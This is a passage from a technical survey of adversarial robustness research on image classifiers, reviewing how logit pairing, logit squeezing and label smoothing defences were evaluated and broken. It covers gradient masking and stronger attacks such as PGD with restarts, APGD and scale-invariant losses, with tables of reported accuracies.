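Engstrom and colleagues raised another objection, which also applies to the published method. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained against targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong class. The original form of adversarial training instead raises the loss for the correct class as far as possible. A network trained only against targeted attacks may never be trained on the worst-case perturbations.

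### Grid search and 10,000 restarts

Three months later, Mosbach and colleagues tested all three penalties, using the recommended batches of half clean and half adversarial images for adversarial pairing. They trained their own networks with clean pairing and squeezing, adding Gaussian noise as in the original, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. They attacked 1,000 test images at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual bound for that dataset.

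They first tried different combinations of step size and number of steps. On MNIST, 200 steps of about 0.2 were much more effective than the standard 40 steps of 0.01. A step of 0.2 covers two thirds of the distance from a pixel's original value to the bound, so it can carry the attack past a small bump in the loss. They then repeated the stronger attack from up to 10,000 random starting points, for a total of up to two million gradient computations per image. On CIFAR-10, they went from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255, with 100 restarts.

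The table gives percentage accuracy under the standard PGD attack, the strongest PGD attack, and SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients.

| Training | MNIST, standard PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | MNIST, SPSA | CIFAR-10, standard PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 44.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 54.1 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
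| Adversarial pairing, cross-entropy on unaltered images | 96.0 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 23.6 | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| Half adversarial images | 95.6 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 18.6 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Half adversarial images, with pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 95.1 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 14.9 |
| Only adversarial images | 95.2 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| Only adversarial images, with pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 95.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 11.7 |

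Changing the attack's step settings and adding restarts each removed much of the apparent robustness. On MNIST, the adversarial accuracy of clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 29.1% with more and larger steps, and to 4.1% with restarts.

Mosbach and colleagues explained the need for restarts by recording the final loss of each of the 10,000 runs on individual images. An attack on a ten-class network has certainly succeeded if the cross-entropy loss exceeds −ln(0.1), about 2.3, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some images in the clean pairing network, only runs from favourable starting points exceeded this loss. If one starting point in 3,000 leads to an adversarial example, a single run has a 0.03% chance of finding one, and 10,000 runs have about a 96% chance.

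### Why the gradient-free attack also overestimated

SPSA was meant to guard against gradient masking. At each step it draws many random vectors v of +1s and −1s, measures the loss at x + cv and x − cv for a small c, and averages the differences to estimate the gradient. It then uses this estimate to increase the loss, as PGD does. This helps when the exact gradient is missing or misleading at a point but the loss still rises steadily over a slightly larger distance.

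The networks with logit penalties instead had a loss with many local maxima. SPSA, like PGD, can stop at these maxima, and Mosbach and colleagues ran it from only one starting point. On MNIST, the squeezed network kept 54.1% accuracy against SPSA, compared with 39.0% against PGD with good step settings and a single start.

Mosbach and colleagues published their networks in the repository *evaluating logit pairing methods* and invited others to break them with less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) describes one such attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient or gradient estimate. With a limit of 20,000 queries per image, it came close to PGD with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and with 100 restarts on CIFAR-10, and it beat the other black-box attacks in the comparison.

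### The small gain from adversarial pairing

Adversarial logit pairing behaved differently from the two penalties that take little compute. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with pairing and cross-entropy on unaltered images kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, against 7.3% and 6.7% for the two versions of adversarial training. Restarts lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. Its training takes about as much compute as adversarial training because the pairing term still requires fresh adversarial examples, even though the cross-entropy term does not use them.

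The benefit of pairing was inconsistent. When Mosbach and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, adding pairing lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so most of the MNIST differences could be chance, though the best CIFAR-10 gain probably is not. They left open whether that gain came from real robustness or from a distorted loss that even their strongest attack had not overcome.

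They also tested pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, again with targeted attacks at ε = 16/255. The accuracy of a pairing network that Kannan and colleagues had released for this dataset fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. When half the training images were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all of them were adversarial, it raised accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%. These gains are far smaller than the sevenfold increase reported for ImageNet.

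The results gave mixed support to Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted training examples. Switching to untargeted examples raised the half-adversarial network's accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 17.9%, but lowered that of the network trained only on adversarial images from 16.3% to 12.5%. After the switch, the second network also classified only 19.6% of unaltered images correctly.

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) compared adversarial logit pairing with plain adversarial training on a larger CIFAR-10 network. Pairing raised accuracy under only two of eight attacks, by one and two points, and both were weaker than PGD with 500 steps. Under PGD-500 at ε = 0.031, pairing kept 50.13% accuracy and plain adversarial training kept 51.63%. Under FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, the figures were 50.54% and 51.23%.

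### Logit penalties inside adversarial training

If pairing does help a little, part of the reason may be that it shrinks the logits. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, expanded the pairing term:

$$\|z(x)-z(\tilde x)\|_2^2 = \|z(x)\|_2^2 - 2\,z(x)^{\top}z(\tilde x) + \|z(\tilde x)\|_2^2 .$$

The first and last terms are logit squeezing of the unaltered and adversarial images, and only the middle term encourages similar logits. On CIFAR-10, pairing reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding squeezing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the gain of pairing under PGD-10, but adding it on top of pairing made the network worse.

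Summers and Dinneen then separated the two effects, using a cross-entropy term to make the two outputs similar and a separate penalty to keep the logits small. They also added mild label smoothing (α = 0.11) and training images blended from two pictures. They tested the result at ε = 0.03 with PGD-1,000 and, on 1,000 images, with SPSA. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | PGD-1,000 | SPSA |
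|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, no adversarial training | 86.9 | 34.4 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Adversarial training | 75.8 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 74.0 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Combined logit penalties | 68.5 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

With label smoothing alone, as with squeezing, accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps grows. The adversarially trained networks lose no accuracy between 20 and 1,000 steps. However, SPSA lowers accuracy more than PGD-1,000 does on both networks with logit penalties, but not on the one with plain adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen took this as a sign that their method and pairing probably mask gradients to some extent. Under SPSA, the gain from pairing shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.7, and the gain from the combined penalties shrinks from 5.9 to 2.5. Each SPSA figure is based on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about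 1.6 points. The combined method also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 7.3 points.

Kanai and colleagues first bounded the logits by passing them through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which confines each output to between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by a constant γ. With one-hot labels, the loss keeps falling as the inputs to the tanh grow, so training makes them very large even though the final logits stay small. These networks had almost no accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 4/255, so small logits are not enough to make a network robust.

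They therefore designed a function that rises to a peak and then falls slightly:

$$g(u) = 2\big(u\,\sigma(u)+\sigma(u)-u\,\sigma(u)^2\big)-1,\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

It peaks at about 1.2 when u ≈ 2.4 and falls to its minimum of about −1.2 when u ≈ −2.4. Moving u beyond these points has no benefit in training, so the logits and the values they are computed from stay bounded.

This design can cause gradient masking because the derivative of g is zero at its peak. When the network fits an image perfectly, its logits have no gradient with respect to the pixels. Kanai and colleagues checked for this by computing the attack with tanh, which keeps rising, in place of g. For networks without adversarial training, this strengthened PGD at perturbation bounds above 10/255. It made little difference at smaller bounds or for adversarially trained networks.

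They attacked their networks with SPSA, Square Attack and PGD-100, and in an appendix with two components of AutoAttack. One was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with the cross-entropy loss. The other was targeted APGD, which aims at chosen wrong classes and uses a ratio of logit gaps as its loss. Both used five restarts. The table shows percentage accuracy at ε = 8/255 for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The last row is TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that pairs output probabilities instead of logits.

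| Training | SPSA | Square Attack | APGD | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.6 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| With logit squeezing | 56.8 | 55.4 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| With label smoothing | 56.6 | 55.6 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| With the bounded function | 58.7 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

The bounded function gained 2.9 points under APGD but only 0.1 under targeted APGD, so nearly all of its advantage depended on the attacker's choice of loss. Squeezing still gained 1.3 points under targeted APGD. This figure favours the defence, because Kanai and colleagues chose among five penalty strengths separately for each attack, without setting aside validation images, while plain adversarial training had no such setting to tune. On a larger network, squeezing lowered accuracy under targeted APGD from 51.6% to 51.4%, and the bounded function lowered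 it to 51.0%.

On both CIFAR-10 networks, targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 0.0% when squeezing, label smoothing or the bounded function was used without adversarial training. The smaller network had kept between 20.1% and 31.7% accuracy under Square Attack, which Kanai and colleagues had taken as evidence that the penalties do more than hide gradients. However, they had limited the attack to 5,000 queries per image, a quarter of the number used in the Square Attack paper's test of logit penalties. They argued that the penalties remain useful against untargeted and black-box attacks, but a white-box attacker who wants any misclassification can run the targeted attack on each wrong class in turn.

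Logit penalties without adversarial training were still in use in 2026. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) presents a defence that trains on partly masked images. The defence resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under APGD with a ratio of logit gaps as its loss. Adding a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that keeps predictions consistent between views of an image raised accuracy under that attack, but lowered it somewhat under PGD and cross-entropy APGD. Kanai and colleagues' results suggest that a targeted attack with restarts would be a harder test of such a penalty.

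## 2019–2020: Label smoothing as a replacement for adversarial training

In a 2016 book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow proposed label smoothing as a substitute for defensive distillation. It needs no teacher network, and smoothing the labels takes no extra computation. Label smoothing outlasted distillation as a defense, and by 2019 researchers were presenting it as an alternative to adversarial training.

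### Where the smoothed probability goes

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, treated smoothing as a family of methods. Each takes a share δ of the probability from the correct class and gives it to other classes according to some distribution q′:

$$q_k = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \delta\,q'_k .$$

They compared four choices of q′:

- Standard smoothing divides δ equally among the wrong classes. On ten classes, this is label smoothing with α = 10δ/9.
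- Adversarial label smoothing gives all of δ to the class with the lowest logit at that moment, which raises the loss as much as possible.
- Boltzmann label smoothing spreads δ over the wrong classes and favours those with low logits, to a degree that a temperature controls.
- Second-best label smoothing gives all of δ to the wrong class with the highest logit.

Substituting the label into the cross-entropy loss gives

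$$\ell = -\log p_y + \delta\Big(z_y - \sum_k q'_k z_k\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalizes the amount by which the correct logit exceeds a weighted average of the others, so every form of label smoothing is also a logit penalty. Second-best smoothing penalizes the gap between the correct logit and the runner-up, which is usually the gap an attacker can close most easily.

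Goibert and Dohmatob described adversarial label smoothing as the counterpart of adversarial training, using the worst label instead of the worst image. In theory, it has the same target as standard smoothing. Whenever one wrong logit is lower than the rest, that class receives all of δ and training raises its logit. This stops only when all the wrong logits are equal, and the optimal gap between them and the correct logit is then the same as under standard smoothing. The four methods performed similarly in the experiments.

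Gradient masking could not affect one of their tests, in which they trained linear classifiers on artificial data with two classes and normally distributed features. The worst perturbation of a linear classifier follows directly from the signs of its weights, so no attack has to search for it. With both 10 and 100 features, adversarial label smoothing gave higher robust accuracy than the classifier that is optimal for unaltered data, especially at small δ. It put more weight on the features with the largest average differences between classes, which a perturbation of fixed size affects least. This gain is real, but it is weak evidence about deep networks, where attacks have to search for the worst perturbation.

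On MNIST, a small convolutional network trained with standard label smoothing at δ = 0.005 kept 81.7% accuracy under repeated FGSM steps at ε = 0.2 and 81.5% at ε = 0.4, while an adversarially trained network fell from 94.0% to 49.8%. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that gains nothing from a larger ε as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Under a CW attack, the smoothed network had 2.2% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network.

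The CW attack appeared to do worse against a ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network kept 15.9% accuracy with standard smoothing at δ = 0.4, compared with 1.5% without smoothing. But Goibert and Dohmatob wrote in a footnote that they had run too few iterations on this network because the attack was slow, and that more "would have broken the models".

### The linear estimate of robustness

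In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues gave the most developed argument for replacing adversarial training. They started from the fact that an attacker has to bring a logit gap to zero. Suppose the logits change linearly with the pixels. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that closes the gap between the correct class y and another class i, the gap shrinks by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient. The gap therefore reaches zero at

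$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i\|_1}.$$

The network should resist any perturbation smaller than the lowest ε_L over the wrong classes. To raise ε_L, a training method can widen the logit gap, shrink the logit gradients, or make the gradients of different classes more alike, so that a perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the wrong ones.

Shafahi and colleagues then measured both parts of the fraction. They had expected adversarial training to widen the gap, but found that it narrows the gap and shrinks the gradient difference much more. The gap narrows because the network makes more errors on adversarial images and cross-entropy loss is very high for errors with large gaps, so training leads to smaller gaps. The researchers reasoned that if the gap and the gradients are linked, a method that directly reduces the gap might also shrink the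 gradients. Label smoothing reduces the gaps and logit squeezing reduces the logits themselves, and neither needs adversarial examples.

Multiplying every logit by a constant c multiplies both the gap and its gradient by c, so ε_L stays the same. Smoothing or squeezing can help only if it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than the gaps. Goibert and Dohmatob missed this because their condition for a successful attack has 1 in place of the logit gap. They concluded that a smoothed network's smaller gradients make it more robust, without accounting for its smaller gaps.

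Shafahi and colleagues measured both gradients and logit gaps, and found that label smoothing alone made ε_L slightly worse on MNIST. The gradients shrank, but the logit gaps shrank too, which cancelled the benefit. Smoothing worked much better when they also added Gaussian noise to the training images. Under PGD-40 at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 0% with smoothing alone (α = 0.2), about 12% with noise alone, and 76.8% with both. Adversarial training reached 93.2%.

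They argued that smoothing controls the network's behaviour only at the training images, while an attack moves the image away from them. Adding noise spreads the training points over a region around each image, so the small gradients should extend over that region too. They also found that smoothing or squeezing with noise left about 400 of the 1,024 units in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network practically inactive, as adversarial training does.

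The estimate can be misleading for these methods because it uses the gradients only at the unaltered image. If the gap is 0.75 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 10, ε_L is 0.075, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 0.031, and the network looks safe. But if the norm rises to 60 once the pixels have moved by 0.01, the first 0.01 closes 0.1 of the gap and the next 0.011 closes the rest. The prediction then changes at 0.021, well inside the bound. Training that flattens the network close to each image can therefore raise ε_L without making the network robust.

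The published figures show the same limit. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, ε_L predicts 54.97% accuracy. This is close to the 56.22% measured under FGSM, as expected, since FGSM also relies on the gradient at the unaltered image. But PGD-20 lowers the accuracy to 45.84%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with strong penalties and noise with a standard deviation of 20 to 40 brightness steps out of 255. Training their most robust networks took about a quarter as much computation as the adversarial training they compared it with. The table shows percentage accuracy at ε = 8/255 for five of their networks. The CW loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.

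| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.25 | 56.22 | 45.84 | 46.90 |
| Squeezing, noise 20 | 92.68 | 76.37 | 52.55 | 48.78 |
| Squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49 | 72.08 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
| Smoothing α = 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70 | 64.77 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Smoothing α = 0.95, noise 40, longer training | 86.12 | 55.11 | 46.82 | 19.27 |
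| Smoothing α = 0.9, noise 30, shorter training | 90.59 | 2.04 | 33.89 | 33.21 |

On this evidence, the case for the squeezed networks looks strong. They beat adversarial training in every column, classifying more unaltered images correctly and resisting PGD-20 better, whichever loss the attacker used.

The last two rows appear only in the appendix, and they undermine PGD-20 as a test of such networks. In the first, the attacker lowers accuracy from 46.82% to 19.27% by replacing the cross-entropy loss with the CW loss. With the cross-entropy loss alone, this network would have seemed slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one. In the last row, a single FGSM step leaves 2.04% accuracy, but twenty smaller steps leave 33.89%. Adversarial examples therefore exist for nearly every image, and PGD-20 fails to find them for about a third of the test set. The same network scored about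 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, in all six tests with examples transferred from another network. This may mean that the network assigns nearly all perturbed images to one class or that something went wrong in the evaluation.

Shafahi and colleagues knew that masking was possible and examined one squeezed network, the one trained with noise 30, more closely. They made four checks:

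- An attack with no bound on the perturbation lowered accuracy to 0%.
- Nine restarts of PGD-20 with the cross-entropy loss lowered it from 52.30% to 49.86%.
- PGD with the CW loss lowered it from 49.73% after 20 steps to 42.36% after 100 and 40.94% after 1,000.
- They plotted the loss around the first eight validation images along two random directions, and saw a smooth surface. Another plot, with one random direction and the direction of the gradient's signs, showed the loss changing mainly along the latter.

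They described the losses in accuracy as slight and concluded that the network did not obstruct the attack. They conceded that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under strong iterative attacks, but still preferred it for its resistance to one-step and transferred attacks, its accuracy on unaltered images and its fast training.

The checks support a weaker conclusion. An unbounded attack that reduces accuracy to 0% shows only that the gradients are not entirely useless. Accuracy fell by nearly nine points between 20 and 1,000 attack steps, a large drop compared with the 0.1 points that Summers and Dinneen measured for an adversarially trained network over the same range. The plots cover eight images, and moving in a random direction among 3,072 pixel values usually has little effect on any network, so smooth plots along such directions can't rule out local maxima on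 the attack's path. Mosbach and colleagues had found many such maxima in networks trained with logit squeezing.

Shafahi and colleagues also did not run an attack that combined many steps with many restarts. Such an attack had reduced the accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed CIFAR-10 network to almost zero. That attack used twice the bound, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but 40.94% is probably still an overestimate.

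On CIFAR-100, the squeezed network was still more accurate than the adversarially trained baseline after 200 attack steps, at 26.00% against 16.50%. But the baseline had trained against an attack of only two steps. Increasing the attack from 7 to 200 steps lowered the squeezed network's accuracy by 11 points and the baseline's by fewer than 4, so the attack was still finding new errors in the squeezed network long after it had nearly converged on the baseline.

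Shafahi and colleagues submitted the paper to the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations and then withdrew it. Li (2020) reports in the reading notes *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that the reviewers presented evidence of possible gradient masking. Li thought the reviewers had been unfair to the analysis of logit gaps but agreed that the results were open to challenge.

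### The gap that smoothing aims for

The effect of label smoothing on the logits is easy to calculate. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, wrote the smoothed loss in terms of the logit gaps M_i = z_y − z_i:

$$\ell = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\neq y} M_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big).$$

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which always falls as the gaps widen. The first term charges for each gap in proportion to its size. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the smoothed label. Every gap then has the same value M, the logarithm of the correct class's label probability, 1 − α + α/K, divided by a wrong class's, α/K. This simplifies to

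$$M = \ln\Big(\frac{K}{\alpha} - K + 1\Big).$$

Fu and colleagues measured the approximate range of logits in trained networks but did not solve for this target gap. The table compares their measurements with the formula's values for ten classes.

| α | Target gap | Lowest and highest logit | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
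| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The measured ranges are slightly wider than the target gaps, as expected, because they cover variation between images and classes. The formula also fits an earlier measurement by Summers and Dinneen. They trained a network with smoothing equivalent to α = 0.83, for which the target gap is 1.1, and its logits spanned about 1.2, compared with about 20 in their network without smoothing.

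Fu and colleagues thought that the narrow range of the logits itself made attacks harder. They sketched two logits as curves over a single input. In the smoothed version, the points where the curves crossed were further apart, leaving fewer adversarial examples within reach. But shrinking both curves by the same factor would leave the crossing points where they were. A crossing moves only if the curves also change shape, and that can't be determined from the range of the logits.

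### Heavy smoothing without noise or adversarial training

Fu and colleagues then tested label smoothing alone, without noise or adversarial examples in training. They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks, a standard large architecture for CIFAR-10, with different smoothing factors α and attacked each with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under attack became high once α exceeded 0.3, peaked at α = 0.9 and then declined, so they used α = 0.9 in all later experiments. Choosing α this way favours the network on which PGD-20 is least effective, whether or not that network is more robust.

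The table shows its percentage accuracy under different attacks, with two adversarially trained networks for comparison. The step size of each ordinary PGD attack is 2ε divided by the number of steps.

| Attack | Smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD-10 | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
| PGD-20 | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
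| PGD-40 | 73.15 | 51.14 | 55.89 |
| PGD-20, CW loss | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| Diversified starts | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

Under the ordinary attacks in the upper part of the table, the smoothed network looks like the best defence of the three by a wide margin, and it is also the most accurate on unaltered images. Its PGD results are already a reason for doubt, because ten steps of ε/5 and the single step of FGSM each find more adversarial examples than twenty steps of ε/10. For the adversarially trained networks, the number of steps matters little after the first ten.

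The three attacks in the lower part were new at the time. MultiTargeted restarts PGD 18 times, targeting a chosen wrong class on each run. Output Diversified Initialization, the attack with diversified starts, first moves the image so that the network's outputs vary and then runs PGD, with 20 restarts. Auto-PGD (APGD) is one of AutoAttack's four components. Fu and colleagues put its result in a column headed AA, although they ran none of the other three. Running the full ensemble could lower the 6.86% but not raise it.

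With label smoothing, accuracy fell from 74.83% under PGD-20 to 0.15% under attacks with diversified starts, so almost none of the apparent robustness was real. The adversarially trained networks lost about two percentage points between PGD-20 and the strongest of these attacks. Fu and colleagues concluded that label smoothing provides neither real nor stable robustness, and attributed the attacks' success mostly to restarts and larger steps.

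They found the same weakness with the original CW attack, which uses Euclidean distance and does not project the image back into the allowed region after each step. With a bound of 140/255, the smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the attack started from the original image and 8.49% when it started from a black image. The starting point changed the accuracy of each adversarially trained network by less than two points. Many papers use the name "CW attack" for a PGD attack with the logit-gap loss. That version left the smoothed network with 74.10% accuracy in the table above, but it differs from the original attack in distance measure as well as method.

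In Summers and Dinneen's tests, even the protection against weaker attacks depended heavily on the dataset. Under PGD-20, smoothing alone kept 34.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3% on house numbers and 0.2% on CIFAR-100. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, a tiny amount of smoothing (α ≈ 0.011) raised accuracy from 6.1% to 38.3%, and Summers and Dinneen could not explain why.

### Transferred attacks and low-stakes uses

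After strong white-box attacks had succeeded against label smoothing, the remaining argument for it was that it might stop attackers who can't see the network and have to transfer adversarial examples from a network of their own.

Shafahi and colleagues had reported more than 73% accuracy for a smoothed CIFAR-10 network under transferred attacks, compared with 64% for adversarial training. They crafted the examples on a public adversarially trained network, which Summers and Dinneen's experiments show is a poor source. Examples from Summers and Dinneen's own adversarially trained network left an undefended network with 75.1% accuracy and a smoothed one with 75.6%, so the test could not show whether a network was defended. When Summers and Dinneen crafted examples on an ordinary network instead, a separately trained undefended network kept 26.8% accuracy and the smoothed one 66.7%. They called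 smoothing a compelling defence against black-box attacks.

Fu and colleagues also transferred attacks from an ordinary network but got the opposite result. Their smoothed network kept 8.15% accuracy against PGD examples and 9.23% against CW examples, while the adversarially trained network kept about 85% against both. The two studies used different architectures, and neither isolated the cause of the difference. Fu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, because a failed attack doesn't show that a network is robust.

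Despite their results, Fu and colleagues considered smoothing worth trying where people need a low level of defence quickly and easily. Smoothing adds almost no training time, keeps accuracy on unaltered images high, and defeated most of the widely used gradient attacks. The recommendation holds only if the attacker runs a standard attack with standard settings directly on the smoothed network, which requires its weights. An attacker without the weights can train an ordinary network on the same data and produce the transferred examples that cut accuracy to 8.15%.

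Fu and colleagues trained without noise, so their results don't directly refute Shafahi and colleagues' recipe. Lee, Bae and Yoon addressed that recipe in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and concluded that label smoothing with Gaussian noise does not increase robustness. They judged networks by the curvature of the loss surface, on the grounds that a robust network's surface bends little. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes away from the image, which ε_L does not measure. They also developed a check for masked gradients based on black-box attacks. Under their evaluation, some falsely robust networks performed up to 32% worse than earlier methods had indicated.

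Later work also claimed that label smoothing without adversarial training makes text models more robust. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, found that it significantly improved the robustness of pretrained language models such as BERT against several popular attacks and reduced overconfident errors on adversarial examples. Such attacks usually rely on the model's output probabilities, which smoothing directly changes. Resetting the temperature before the attack, as Raina and colleagues did with overconfident classifiers, would show how much of the gain comes from the scale of the outputs.

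## 2020: How the attacks fail, and attacks that repair the failure

By 2020, researchers had broken most networks trained with high temperatures, logit penalties or smoothed labels, usually by adding steps and restarts or changing the loss until accuracy fell. Work from that year onwards explained why the standard attack, PGD on the cross-entropy loss, had missed so many adversarial examples. Some networks have logits so large that the gradient rounds to zero. Others have small logits that barely differ between the wrong classes, so the gradient averages over all of them. In a third group, the gradient of the correct logit dominates that of the wrong one. Each problem needs a different fix, and fixing one can make another worse.

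### Logits that are too large

Research on distilled networks had already shown in 2016 that very large logits can make the whole input gradient zero. Croce and Hein found the same fault in a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 paper on controlling decision boundaries, which did not use distillation. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran PGD on 1,000 test images for 100 steps at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to restore the gradient and make the estimate of robustness much more accurate. On the whole test set, the network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under AutoAttack.

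An attacker could search for a good divisor for every network, but Croce and Hein preferred a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The CW loss of earlier tests, also called the margin loss, avoids most of the trouble. It still changes with the scale, however, and an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They therefore divided the margin by a second difference of logits and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

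$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where m is the highest wrong logit, z_(1) the largest logit of all and z_(3) the third largest. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong.

Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits (3, 1, 0.5), and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is (1 − 3)/(3 − 0.5) = −0.8 and the cross-entropy is 0.197. If the logits are 100 times larger, the DLR loss is −200/250, which is still −0.8. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of at most 10⁻⁸⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so both the cross-entropy and its gradient are zero.

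Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. APGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger.

Yu and Xu (2023) pointed out in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that gradients can go wrong well before they reach zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Suppose the logit of one wrong class is 18 below the correct logit. The wrong class's probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which the format can store, but the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The correct logit's coefficient in the gradient, p_y − 1, is then zero, while the wrong logit keeps its coefficient. The attack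 still raises the wrong logit but no longer acts to lower the correct one.

Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors"), divides all logits by the current gap Δ between the two largest and then applies cross-entropy. It treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits (3, 1, 0.5) become (1.5, 0.5, 0.25), and so do logits 100 times as large.

MIFPE always rescales the leading gap to 1, a value its inventors chose by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the best value. If the attacker multiplies the logits by c, the leading gap enters the gradient with the coefficient c(1 − p), where p is the rescaled probability of the predicted class. This product is small when c is small, and also when c is large, because p then approaches 1. The rounding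 error has a fixed upper bound, so it matters least where the product peaks. Their version, T-MIFPE, recomputes the peak before every step. For the logits (3, 1, 0.5), it would set the leading gap to about 1.3, making the coefficient only 5% larger than under MIFPE.

They tested both losses with 100 steps of PGD. The table shows percentage accuracy for three of their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) is designed to increase each training image's distance to the decision boundary. GAMA, an attack that Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues published in 2020, uses a margin loss with an added term that compares the network's outputs for the perturbed and original images.

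| Loss | Network with oversized logits | MMA | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12 | 47.69 | 55.21 |
| Margin loss | 40.07 | 48.66 | 53.94 |
| DLR | 45.10 | 48.69 | 54.11 |
| GAMA | 79.69 | 48.07 | 53.38 |
| MIFPE | 40.15 | 47.24 | 53.27 |
| T-MIFPE | 40.12 | 47.05 | 53.27 |
| AutoAttack | 39.77 | 39.76 | 53.08 |

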